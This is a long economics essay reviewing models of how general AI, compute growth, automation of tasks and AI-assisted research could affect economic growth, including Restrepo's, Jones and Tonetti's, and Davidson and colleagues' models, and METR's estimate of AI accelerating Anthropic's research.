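A limit on compute would matter a great deal for growth. If both compute and the number of workers are bounded, and nothing else improves, output is bounded too, even if AI can do every task cheaply. This result does not depend on anything special about physical work. The definition of a bottleneck covers only economies whose output grows without limit, so it does not help identify which work matters when output is bounded.

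With an infinite α and unlimited compute, Bara assumes that σ between cognitive and physical work is one. He derives the growth rate of output as

(1 − β) × growth of compute + β × (growth of the workforce + growth of its productivity)

where β is the share of income that goes to physical work. If β is 0.5, compute grows by 20% a year, the workforce is constant and its productivity improves by 2%, output grows by 11%. Bara suggests that investing in better tools, exoskeletons and other ways to make physical workers more productive could pay off more than expanding compute. In this example, an extra percentage point of growth in workers' productivity adds as much to output growth as an extra point of growth in compute.

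The choice of σ matters as much here as the infinite α. If σ were 2, physical workers' share of income would shrink towards zero, and output would eventually grow as fast as compute, even if machines never did their work. If σ were 0.5, their share would approach 100%, and long-run output could grow only as fast as the workforce and its productivity allowed.

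## The case that unautomated tasks hold output back

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both of Stanford University, treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, as Restrepo does. But Restrepo leaves open the value of σ, which governs how tasks combine, while Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes every task essential. As compute gets cheaper, the tasks it can do become plentiful and the others become the scarce ones.

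Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the history of computing to illustrate how unautomated tasks hold output back. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. The number of transistors grew by roughly 40% a year over this period, while US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since the 1870s.

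None of this refutes Restrepo, because his first premise did not hold for most of those decades, when nobody knew how to make computers do most kinds of work. But the record does show that compute can expand enormously without speeding up growth in an economy where it can do only some of the tasks. In slides from May 2026, Jones also raises the possibility that inventions like the computer kept growth from falling below 2%.

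The evidence for a low σ comes mainly from the estimates for capital and labour mentioned earlier, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits on σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in the tasks that machines already do, and also give them some tasks that people were doing. The studies measure both responses together, but σ between tasks reflects only the first. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of US income has fallen since 2000, as expected for an input that becomes very cheap if σ is below one.

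### What free software would be worth

Suppose AI made all software free and unlimited. Output would rise to the ceiling set by the remaining tasks. To derive that ceiling, divide the economy's tasks into F, those that become free, and R, the rest. With a constant σ, output Y satisfies

Y^(−k) = a·F^(−k) + b·R^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

and a and b are fixed weights. In competitive markets, each term on the right is the same fraction of the total as that group's share of output. If F has a share s, then

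b·R^(−k) = (1 − s)·Y^(−k)

When σ is below one, k is positive, so F^(−k) shrinks to zero as F becomes infinite. Only the term for R remains, and output rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so infinite software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the gain is 0.9%.

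The table shows output after the change as a multiple of output before it. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work, which assumes that labour receives two-thirds of income and that half of that share pays for cognitive work.

| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
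| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The published version of Jones's essay estimates that automating half the economy would raise output by 19%, according to its editor, Timothy Taylor, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). That matches an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.2. At 0.5, output would double. The choice of σ hardly matters for automating software, because the gain is small either way. Once most of the economy is automated, σ matters more than anything else, and nobody has measured it in such an economy.

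These one-off gains end when output reaches its new level, but they could look dramatic until then. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points a year to growth.

Jones and Tonetti's calculation assumes "no other changes", so the people and machines that used to do the tasks that are now free do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, output would instead rise by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)). Free software would then raise output by about 4% with σ at 0.5, and free cognitive work would raise it by 78% instead of 19% with σ at 0.3. Few lawyers could work well as electricians straight away, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow as people retrained. The gain would still be limited, because the remaining tasks would still need people.

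### Where past productivity growth came from

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to growth so far, using official US data on output, labour and capital in the private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They study farming over nearly the same period, and the computer, motor vehicle, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle perform, then estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to refine it.

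They use it to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that increases in labour and capital cannot account for. In the private business sector, it averaged 1.2% a year. They split it into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity across the board. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start from the 2.3% annual growth in labour-augmenting productivity. They then subtract the effect of workers concentrating on fewer tasks, which in their model equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or about 2.4% a year. This leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year.

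Improvements in machines must therefore account for all the growth. With capital's share averaging 0.35, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap is at least 3.2 points in every sector that Jones and Tonetti study, and 9.5 points in the computer industry. These figures are minimums if the tasks firms automate require, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti consider this likely because machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

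Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first. A bakery buys a kneading machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a baker doing the kneading, so its costs don't change that day. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If it improves by 4% a year while bakers do not, after 20 years the bakery gets more than twice as much kneading for its money.

To measure the gains from automating more tasks, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the private business sector's productivity growth to 2023 would have disappeared, cutting the annual rate from 1.2% to about 0.2%. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in machines would then have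 added little to growth.

The corresponding loss in farming is 28%. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation stopped in 1987 instead, the loss is 20% in the computer industry, 50% in both retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

The 87% estimate is sensitive to σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have declined since 1950. It also depends on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half as high as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in the private business sector shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They acknowledge that without new tasks to automate, researchers would presumably have worked on other things.

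If the estimates are roughly right, past growth needed machines both to improve and to spread to new tasks. In that case, adding computing capacity year after year would achieve little if AI kept doing the same work. An unusually fast spread of AI to new tasks, however, could raise growth well above its historical rate.

### Two simulated futures

In their model of the future, Jones and Tonetti assume the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research. Discoveries improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and the extra output pays for more research. People get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection, and σ stays at 0.3.

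One scenario assumes past trends continue, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In Jones's slides, which have newer figures than the March draft of the paper, income per person in this scenario is 4% above its existing trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060, when growth is still below 3% a year.

The other scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as the computer industry's have, with a gap of 9.5 points. Growth reaches 7.3% a year in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income per person is about three times its trend level. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than double the long-run US rate, so its dates are best read as years after such rapid improvement begins.

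Jones and Tonetti run both scenarios under three assumptions about how many tasks people keep in the long run. In one, people keep 3% of tasks forever. In another, machines eventually do everything. In the intermediate case, their baseline, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

- If people keep some tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. The same happens if they keep 5%. With σ at 0.3, making the other 95% free would raise output 3.6 times and then contribute nothing further.
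- If machines eventually do everything, growth accelerates without limit. In the March draft, the computer-industry scenario produces infinite income before 2060. Real income cannot be infinite, so the date marks the point by which the model has stopped being usable.
- In the intermediate case, growth also explodes before 2060 in the fast scenario. In the slow one, it climbs towards 19% a year, but so gradually that this has little effect for generations.

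In the slow scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Data from the next few decades might therefore be of little help in telling which path the economy is on.

The outcome of the intermediate case depends on the strength of the feedback from output to research and back to output. Jones and Tonetti measure it with

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

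Growth explodes if Φ is above one. With people improving by 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7% and initial output growth of 3%, the formula gives a Φ of 0.98, close to the full model's 0.95. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, the formula gives a Φ of roughly 2.

By the same formula, an automation rate of 1.75% would bring Φ up to one. ChatGPT's estimates are nowhere near accurate enough to distinguish 1.70% from 1.75%, so we can't tell from the model whether growth would eventually explode if past trends continued. Jones and Tonetti's result did change between versions of the work. In January, with σ at 0.5, they had a Φ of 1.4 and infinite income after about 178 years, but the March baseline for the same scenario has no explosion.

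The forecasts for the next few decades changed much less. The January draft by Jones and Tonetti and the May slides both put the gain in output at 4% by 2040. For 2060, the draft put it at 19% and the slides put it at 15%. The speed at which machines improve and take over tasks does change the near-term forecasts, and it is the main difference between the slow and fast scenarios.

### How soon the last links could go

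Critics have focused on that speed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that a discovery in the model improves machines by the same proportion in every task, so machines stay worst at the same tasks. In practice, automating the tasks that hold back output would bring the largest rewards, so companies would aim their research at those tasks.

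*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models an economy in which machines get better at a task as data about it accumulates, and data accumulates where companies invest. When σ is below one, investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with little data, and machines end up doing everything. A low σ therefore makes the remaining tasks a tighter limit on output, but it also draws in the investment that automates them. That investment would not help with a task that machines could not learn from any amount of data.

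One of Coey's two other proposals about the workforce is to add "digital workers", which companies could produce through investment, as a separate kind of labour. In his equation, they enter each task exactly as machines do, so they would change the forecast only if they were good at tasks that other machines do badly. Assuming that they would be is again a claim about how soon AI can take over the remaining work.

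Coey also suggests that people and machines may do some of the hardest tasks together. Better machines would then make people more productive at those tasks, so their productivity growth need not stay at 0.5% a year. This rate matters most if people keep some tasks permanently, because long-run economic growth then equals it. Jones and Tonetti have no direct measurement of the rate, and Coey has no alternative estimate. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building the models.

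Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast scenario. He argues that AI broke with the historical pattern about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show such a break.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for decades: caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. But McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He thinks robots capable of general work will arrive around the end of the decade.

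People did 19% of tasks in 2023, by ChatGPT's estimates. For that share to fall to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year. If they took over 1.7% each year, the same fall would take about 170 years, and at the computer industry's rate of 4.2% it would take 70.

McCluskey's case is stronger for cognitive work than for physical work. For cognitive work, he cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which show that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. For physical work, he relies mostly on demonstrations of robot dexterity and assumes that ordinary engineering can solve the remaining hardware problems. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because they have spread gradually in the more than 20 years since driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

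According to the newsletter Future Economist, Jones conceded at a lecture in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI progress over the past few years, but he thought they might still be overlooking obstacles to using AI widely. A system that can do a job in a test may take years to change how companies work, and McCluskey says little about that delay.

McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. This is true if investment can expand whatever remains scarce, because the economy can then increase all tasks together. If energy or land cannot keep up, σ determines how much the shortage slows growth, just as it does when human work is scarce. McCluskey expects energy to be one of the limits after 2030.

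Neither side disputes what happens if machines take over every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output then becomes proportional to the stock of machines, just as it becomes proportional to compute in Restrepo's. Research also keeps improving the machines, which makes growth faster still. McCluskey believes he would get his own forecast from Jones's model if he entered his own assumptions about automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

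The dispute is partly about which tasks an economy has to automate. If σ is 0.3 for all tasks, professional sport is as essential as electrical wiring. McCluskey and Restrepo both doubt that growth depends on work like professional sport. They are probably right about sport, since we can infer little about any one task from estimates of σ averaged over a whole economy.

Wiring is a more convincing weak link, because new factories and data centres cannot run without it, but a sufficiently capable robot could do it. People might insist on human carers for people with dementia and human teachers for small children, however good the machines became. It is less clear that the rest of the economy would have to stop growing if the number of carers and teachers stayed the same.

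## The case that research adds to what compute can do

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth can explode because research keeps improving the machines. Restrepo's basic model has no research. Once general AI exists, the economy grows just by adding compute. This supports his claim that other technological progress is not required, but his own extension of the model implies that such progress could add a great deal.

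### Better algorithms after general AI

Algorithms are the simplest case, because the basic model already includes their effect. In the earlier two-task example, output is (Q + 400)/4 once compute is used in both tasks. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute each task needs. Each unit of compute now does twice as much work, and the 100 workers are worth 200 units of compute instead of 400, so output becomes (Q + 200)/2. With 1,600 units of compute, output rises from 500 to 900. Pay stays at 1 per worker, so the whole gain goes to the owners of compute.

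Halving every α therefore raises what compute produces by as much as doubling Q would. If α keeps falling at the same rate in every task, then in the long run

growth of output = growth of compute + rate at which α falls

If compute grows by 20% a year and α falls by 5% a year, output eventually grows by about 26% a year, slightly more than the sum of the two rates because the gains compound.

Restrepo excludes this possibility by assuming that each α settles at a final value above zero. His result that output and compute grow at the same rate therefore applies to an economy whose AI software has stopped improving. He roughly estimates, from figures for the human brain, that replacing one person in the long run would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, but he does not say when algorithms might reach that level.

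This premise matters a lot because algorithms have recently improved very fast. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI of how AI automation could affect the world economy, cites estimates that the compute needed to train a neural network to a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. If α halved every year while compute grew by 20% a year, output would grow by 140% a year.

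That figure is not a forecast, because the estimates concern training, which happens once per model, while α is the compute needed to run AI in place of a worker. The two are linked, since a model with less training can often match a better one by computing for longer on each problem. Epoch AI estimates that, within limits, using 10 to 100 times as much compute to run a model can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. But nobody has measured how fast α is falling across the economy.

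There are reasons to expect α to settle eventually. Many standard algorithms already run as fast as mathematics allows, at least in the way their running time grows with the size of the problem. *GATE* therefore puts a ceiling on software efficiency and multiplies the rate of progress by

(log of the ceiling − log of current efficiency) / (log of the ceiling − log of initial efficiency)

If algorithms can become at most a million times as efficient as they were at the start, progress has slowed to half speed by the time their efficiency has risen a thousandfold. With such a ceiling, better algorithms could make the economy far richer without changing its growth rate in the very long run.

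Progress would also have to reach every kind of work. Suppose algorithms kept improving only in tasks that take up half of all compute, and σ between those tasks and the rest were 0.5. Output per unit of compute could then at most quadruple, even if compute moved freely to the tasks where algorithms had not improved.

### Using compute for science

Restrepo's extension covers technology of all kinds. Output becomes Z × F(X₁, X₂, …), where Z is the economy's stock of productive knowledge. People and compute do scientific work in the same way as other work, with a finite compute cost for every scientific task, and knowledge grows according to

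growth of Z = Z^(−β) × research

β measures how much harder discoveries become as knowledge advances. If β is 2, an economy with twice as much knowledge needs four times as much research to keep knowledge growing at the same rate.

Suppose a fixed share of compute goes to science. Research then eventually grows as fast as compute. For knowledge to grow steadily, Z^β has to keep pace with research, so β times the growth of Z must equal the growth of compute. Output is proportional to knowledge multiplied by the compute left for production, which gives

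growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, knowledge grows by 5% and output by 15%. If all compute went to production, output would grow by 10%, because a fixed number of human scientists could not keep knowledge growing at a steady rate. If all compute went to science, output would grow by only 5%, because a fixed number of people would have to make all the goods.

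Over 30 years, growth of 10% a year makes an economy 17 times as large, while growth of 15% makes it 66 times as large. An economy could grow for ever without research, but it would end up far poorer than it could have been.

The same equation explains why growth has depended on people until now. When only people can do research, the growth rate of knowledge eventually equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β, so technology stagnates if the population stops growing. In Restrepo's result, compute replaces researchers, so output could keep growing even while the population shrank.

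How much research adds depends on 1/β, the long-run percentage growth in technology from each 1% of growth in research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, and a later estimate of 3/5 that corrects for a decline in the average ability of researchers as the profession expanded. That decline would not affect AI, since an economy could run many copies of its best model. If compute grows by 10%, output would grow by 13.3% under the first estimate and 16% under the second.

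### How much compute should go to science

The long-run growth rate is the same whether science gets 1% of compute or 50%, as long as the share stays constant. The share does affect how much the economy produces at any given time, because giving science more compute produces more knowledge but leaves less compute to put that knowledge to use.

Restrepo derives the share that would make people best off in the long run:

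share for science = g / (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

Here g is the growth rate of compute, ρ is the rate at which people discount future welfare, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If g is 10%, β is 2, ρ is 2% and γ is 1, the best share is 29%. If γ is 2 instead, the best share falls to 16%, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to sacrifice for the future.

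If people did not discount the future and γ were 1, the best share for science would be one third, which also gives the highest long-run path for output. Output would eventually be almost four times as large as it would be if science got only 1%. Restrepo adds that an economy whose science lags behind its research capacity should at first give science more than the long-run share. So an economy that followed his advice would do a lot of research, even though it could grow without any.

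Companies might invest less in research than would be efficient, because an inventor often captures only part of the benefit of a discovery. GATE includes an optional setting for this underinvestment. Trammell and Korinek describe a stronger obstacle in some growth models: if discoveries come too quickly, each one becomes obsolete before its owner can recover the cost, so companies slow their research even when faster progress is technically possible. Public funding could help, but Restrepo's 29% assumes an efficient economy and is not a forecast of what markets would deliver.

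### Why Restrepo's version does not explode

In Restrepo's model, AI that does science cannot set off runaway growth, because the growth rate of compute is set outside the model. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year, β is 2, and a burst of discoveries pushes knowledge growth up to 10%. Z² then grows by about 20% a year while research grows by 10%, so the difficulty of making discoveries rises faster than the amount of research. Knowledge growth falls back towards 5%. Restrepo concludes that an explosion would take "an exploding amount of compute".

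But in a real economy, firms buy chips with part of the economy's output. If knowledge doubled, each chip would help produce twice as much, and the same share of output would buy twice as many new chips. Compute would then grow faster and speed up research, which would raise output again.

Trammell and Korinek give a condition for this loop to produce explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and output in the model becomes infinite by a certain date. Suppose output is proportional to Z × K^a and research is proportional to K^b, where K is capital, including chips, and grows in line with output. Growth explodes if

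b / (1 − a) > β

If β is 3, in line with the estimate for the whole economy, and a and b are both one third, the left side is 0.5 and there is no explosion. In Restrepo's economy, compute eventually accounts for nearly all production and research, so a and b approach one and the left side grows without limit. No value of β can then prevent an explosion. Even if land kept an exponent of 0.05 in production, the left side would be 20.

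Restrepo's finding that growth stays steady once science is automated depends on taking the supply of compute as given. If the economy instead uses part of its output to build more compute, his other assumptions imply explosive growth until it reaches some physical limit.

### Automating research but not production

The result changes if AI takes over research while people remain necessary for production. Better technology then raises output, which pays for more machines to do research, but if returns to research are low, each round of this loop adds less than the one before. With returns of 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology raises output and research capital by 1%, which improves technology by a further 0.33%, then 0.11%, and so on, for a total of 1.5%.

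Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would probably not keep growth going without population growth. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. If the return to research were above one, however, growth would continue even without population growth, because each round of research would add more than the last. By contrast, they find that automating production raises growth substantially under almost any standard assumptions.

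There could still be a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months. If discoveries during the burst also made it possible to automate production, the acceleration could become permanent.

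Returns to research may also be higher in the industries that matter most for AI. Computer chips have improved much faster than the number of chip researchers has grown, which implies a return of about 5. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek infer a return above 1. They caution that the chip estimate assumes no help from advances in other industries, and that the software estimate leaves out spillovers and other inputs.

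The need for real-world experience could also limit the gains. Much of what AI systems have learned came from text that people had already put on the internet. If further progress requires information from people and machines doing real work, even a huge number of virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate it. Some experiments also have to be done in sequence, however many researchers are available.

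### Feedback between sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study cases where AI does some but not all of the work in each part of the economy. Better software and chips help AI do research, which in turn improves software and chips. AI also raises output, part of which pays for more chips. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

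A simplified calculation shows how they combine. Let AI labour be the amount of human work that AI can do. It rises with the number of chips and with the efficiency of each chip and of the software. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does 10% of the tasks in a sector and σ between tasks is one, the work done in that sector rises by 0.1%. In chip research, with a return of 5, chips then improve by 0.5%, which raises AI labour by a further 0.5%. In production, output rises by 0.1%, and so does the number of chips the economy can buy.

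The table adds up these effects, using returns of 1/3 for general research, 5 for chips and 1.2 for software. The software figure illustrates a return slightly above one. General research counts for half as much as production (1/3 × 1.5), because each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5% when labour receives two-thirds of income.

| Further rise in AI labour, in %, after an initial rise of 1% | AI does 10% of tasks everywhere | AI does 20% of tasks everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks |
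|---|---|---|---|
| Through production | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Through general research | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Through software research | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Through chip research | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1.53 |

If the total is above one, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one and growth explodes. When AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the total is 7.7 times that share, so the threshold is 13% of tasks. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold from their own calibration in a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

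Below the threshold, the loops still amplify other sources of growth, and do so much more strongly as the total approaches one. At a total of 0.77, an initial 1% increase in AI labour eventually becomes 4.3%. In Davidson and colleagues' calibration, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth.

The threshold depends heavily on the return to chip research. If that return were 1 instead of 5, the threshold in this calculation would be 27% instead of 13%. The case in the last column of the table would still be explosive, but only because the assumed return to software research is above one. With returns of 0.8 in software and 1 in chips, the total for that case would be 0.93.

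Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. With parameters based on trends in AI progress, simulated output becomes infinite within six years. If the loops were only just strong enough for an explosion, the same outcome could take many decades. Anton Korinek, a coauthor of the paper, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

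Both the 13% threshold and the six-year simulation leave out the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti emphasise. If σ is below one rather than equal to one, the total in the table falls as AI labour becomes plentiful, and growth can fade out. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

By Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates, machines have taken over about 70% of the tasks that people in US private business were still doing in 1950, yet growth did not accelerate. The feedback loops were weaker then, because machines did little of the research that improved them. Still, this history suggests that reaching 13% automation would not be enough unless automation continued unusually fast.

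### A model with ceilings on research

GATE gives research a more limited role than Davidson and colleagues do. Spending on research raises the efficiency of chips and AI software, each up to a ceiling, and better AI leads to more automation and output. Technology outside AI, such as medicines and engines, does not improve, so in this respect GATE resembles Restrepo's basic model.

Epoch AI is concerned that leaving general research out of GATE ignores one of the most widely discussed effects of AI on growth and may make the model's results too conservative. Including it would produce explosive growth for many parameter values, which the model could not handle without further limits on energy, heat and materials. GATE therefore lacks a general technology loop because of a modelling choice, which is not evidence that the loop is weak.

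The model does reflect the fact that a better algorithm can make every existing chip more useful at once, while a better chip design helps only as factories build new chips. *GATE* assumes that about 30% of existing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. A software loop could therefore run much faster than a chip loop, even if research on chips has higher returns.

But GATE combines all software progress into one number, so it cannot distinguish algorithms that reduce the compute a task needs from those that let AI do a new task. In Restrepo's terms, the first kind lowers a finite α and the second makes an infinite α finite. The second kind matters more if the tasks AI cannot do are the ones that limit growth. Epoch AI also leaves data out of the model, and warns that a data shortage could delay automation even if compute were abundant.

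### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

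Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's main measure, an index that combines results from many tests of AI capability. Anthropic's scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

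METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was ambiguous.

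The finding supports the view that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but not yet the view that this feedback is strong enough to make progress keep accelerating. Even a single jump in research effort speeds up progress for a time. In the model of knowledge used above, if the return to software research were 1.2 and AI permanently doubled research effort, progress would be twice as fast at first. It would then slow to its old pace, leaving software about 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been without the extra effort. The pace would keep rising only if better AI kept adding to research effort faster than new ideas became harder to find.

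METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could still hit a bottleneck. The extrapolation also goes well beyond what METR measured, because progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to work where success is harder to judge.

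The index is also hard to convert into economic terms. A model whose score rises twice as fast does not necessarily need half as much compute to replace a worker, and METR did not measure α. METR also did not study research on chips, which in the calculation above has the largest effect for each share of tasks that AI takes over.

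## What it takes for computing capacity to keep growing

Restrepo assumes that compute, Q, grows every year without anyone having to pay for it. In practice, compute consists of chips, data centres, power plants and, for physical work, robots. Making them uses up output that people could have consumed instead. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model how compute is produced, because the pace of the transition to general AI depends heavily on it. Modelling this also shows how much of the growth in compute requires better technology and how much requires only saving.

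### Building compute out of output

Suppose general AI exists and compute has grown so far that human work adds almost nothing. Output is then Y = aQ, where a is what one unit of compute produces in a year. People invest a share i of output in new compute at a price of p per unit, and a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out each year. They buy iY/p new units a year, which equals i·a·Q/p. Dividing by Q and subtracting wear gives

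growth of compute = i·a/p − δ

Output grows at the same rate, because it is proportional to Q.

For example, suppose a unit of compute costs $1,000 and produces $500 of output a year. An economy with 1,000 units produces $500,000. If it invests 56% of that, or $280,000, it gains 280 new units while 100 old ones wear out, so it ends the year with 1,180. The following year, output, investment, and the numbers of units added and worn out are all 18% larger.

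In this example, no technology improves, and the economy keeps building more of the same factories to make more of the same chips. "Compute alone" could therefore mean something stronger than Restrepo claims. He counts improvements in chips as part of the growth of Q, but with enough investment, growth could continue even if chips never improved again.

Growth speeds up if p falls. If better chips cut the cost of a unit to $500, the same spending buys 560 units and growth rises to 46%. If p keeps falling, the growth rate keeps rising, as Trammell and Korinek show for machines in general. They add that people would not normally cut their saving fast enough to prevent this. So Moore's law, which Restrepo cites to support steady growth in Q, would produce accelerating growth in a fully automated economy.

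A rise in p slows growth. If the cost of a unit doubles, growth drops from 18% to 4%. At 2.8 times the original cost, new units only replace those that wear out, so capacity stops growing.

### How much people would have to invest

The numbers in the example come from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which simulates an economy where machines become able to do all human work within 20 years, or within five in a more aggressive scenario. Growth then settles at 18% a year. Each year, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output, and 10% of capital wears out.

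Households in the simulation choose how much to invest by weighing consumption now against consumption later. In the long run, this gives

growth = (A − ρ − δ)/η

where A is the yearly output from each unit of capital (a/p above), ρ is the discount rate, and η, like γ earlier, is how quickly extra consumption loses value. With A at 0.5, ρ at 4%, δ at 10% and η at 2, growth is 18%. The investment share that pays for it is (0.18 + 0.10)/0.5, or 56% of output. Households are willing to invest that much because each dollar of capital earns 40 cents a year after wear.

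In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) uses the 18% figure in a calculator for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and notes that other combinations give the same growth. For instance, if people invested 25% of output and 5% of capital wore out each year, each dollar of capital would have to produce 92 cents a year. The table compares this with other cases.

| Share of output invested | Yearly output per dollar of compute | Yearly wear | Growth |
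|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | $0.50 | 10% | 18% |
| 25% | $0.50 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 25% | $0.92 | 5% | 18% |
| 56% | $0.50 | 30% | −2% |
| 56% | $1.00 | 10% | 46% |

The 30% depreciation rate in the fourth row comes from the GATE model. Part of it reflects older chips becoming obsolete as better ones arrive, which would not happen if chips stopped improving. The rate is therefore probably too high for an economy with fixed technology, but the row shows how much depends on how long the equipment lasts.

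The yearly output per dollar is the least certain of these numbers. Korinek and Suh call their value of 0.5 standard in the literature, but they did not measure it for an automated economy. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate for a capital stock of robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. If the value were 0.25, the formula would give growth of 5.5% instead of 18%. The calibration shows that rapid growth is possible without better technology, but it gives little reason to expect 18% in particular.

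### Growth can stall before compute takes over

Compute can keep growing at a constant price only if i·a/p exceeds δ. Restrepo's premise that Q grows without bound could therefore fail even if AI could do every task and no natural resource were scarce.

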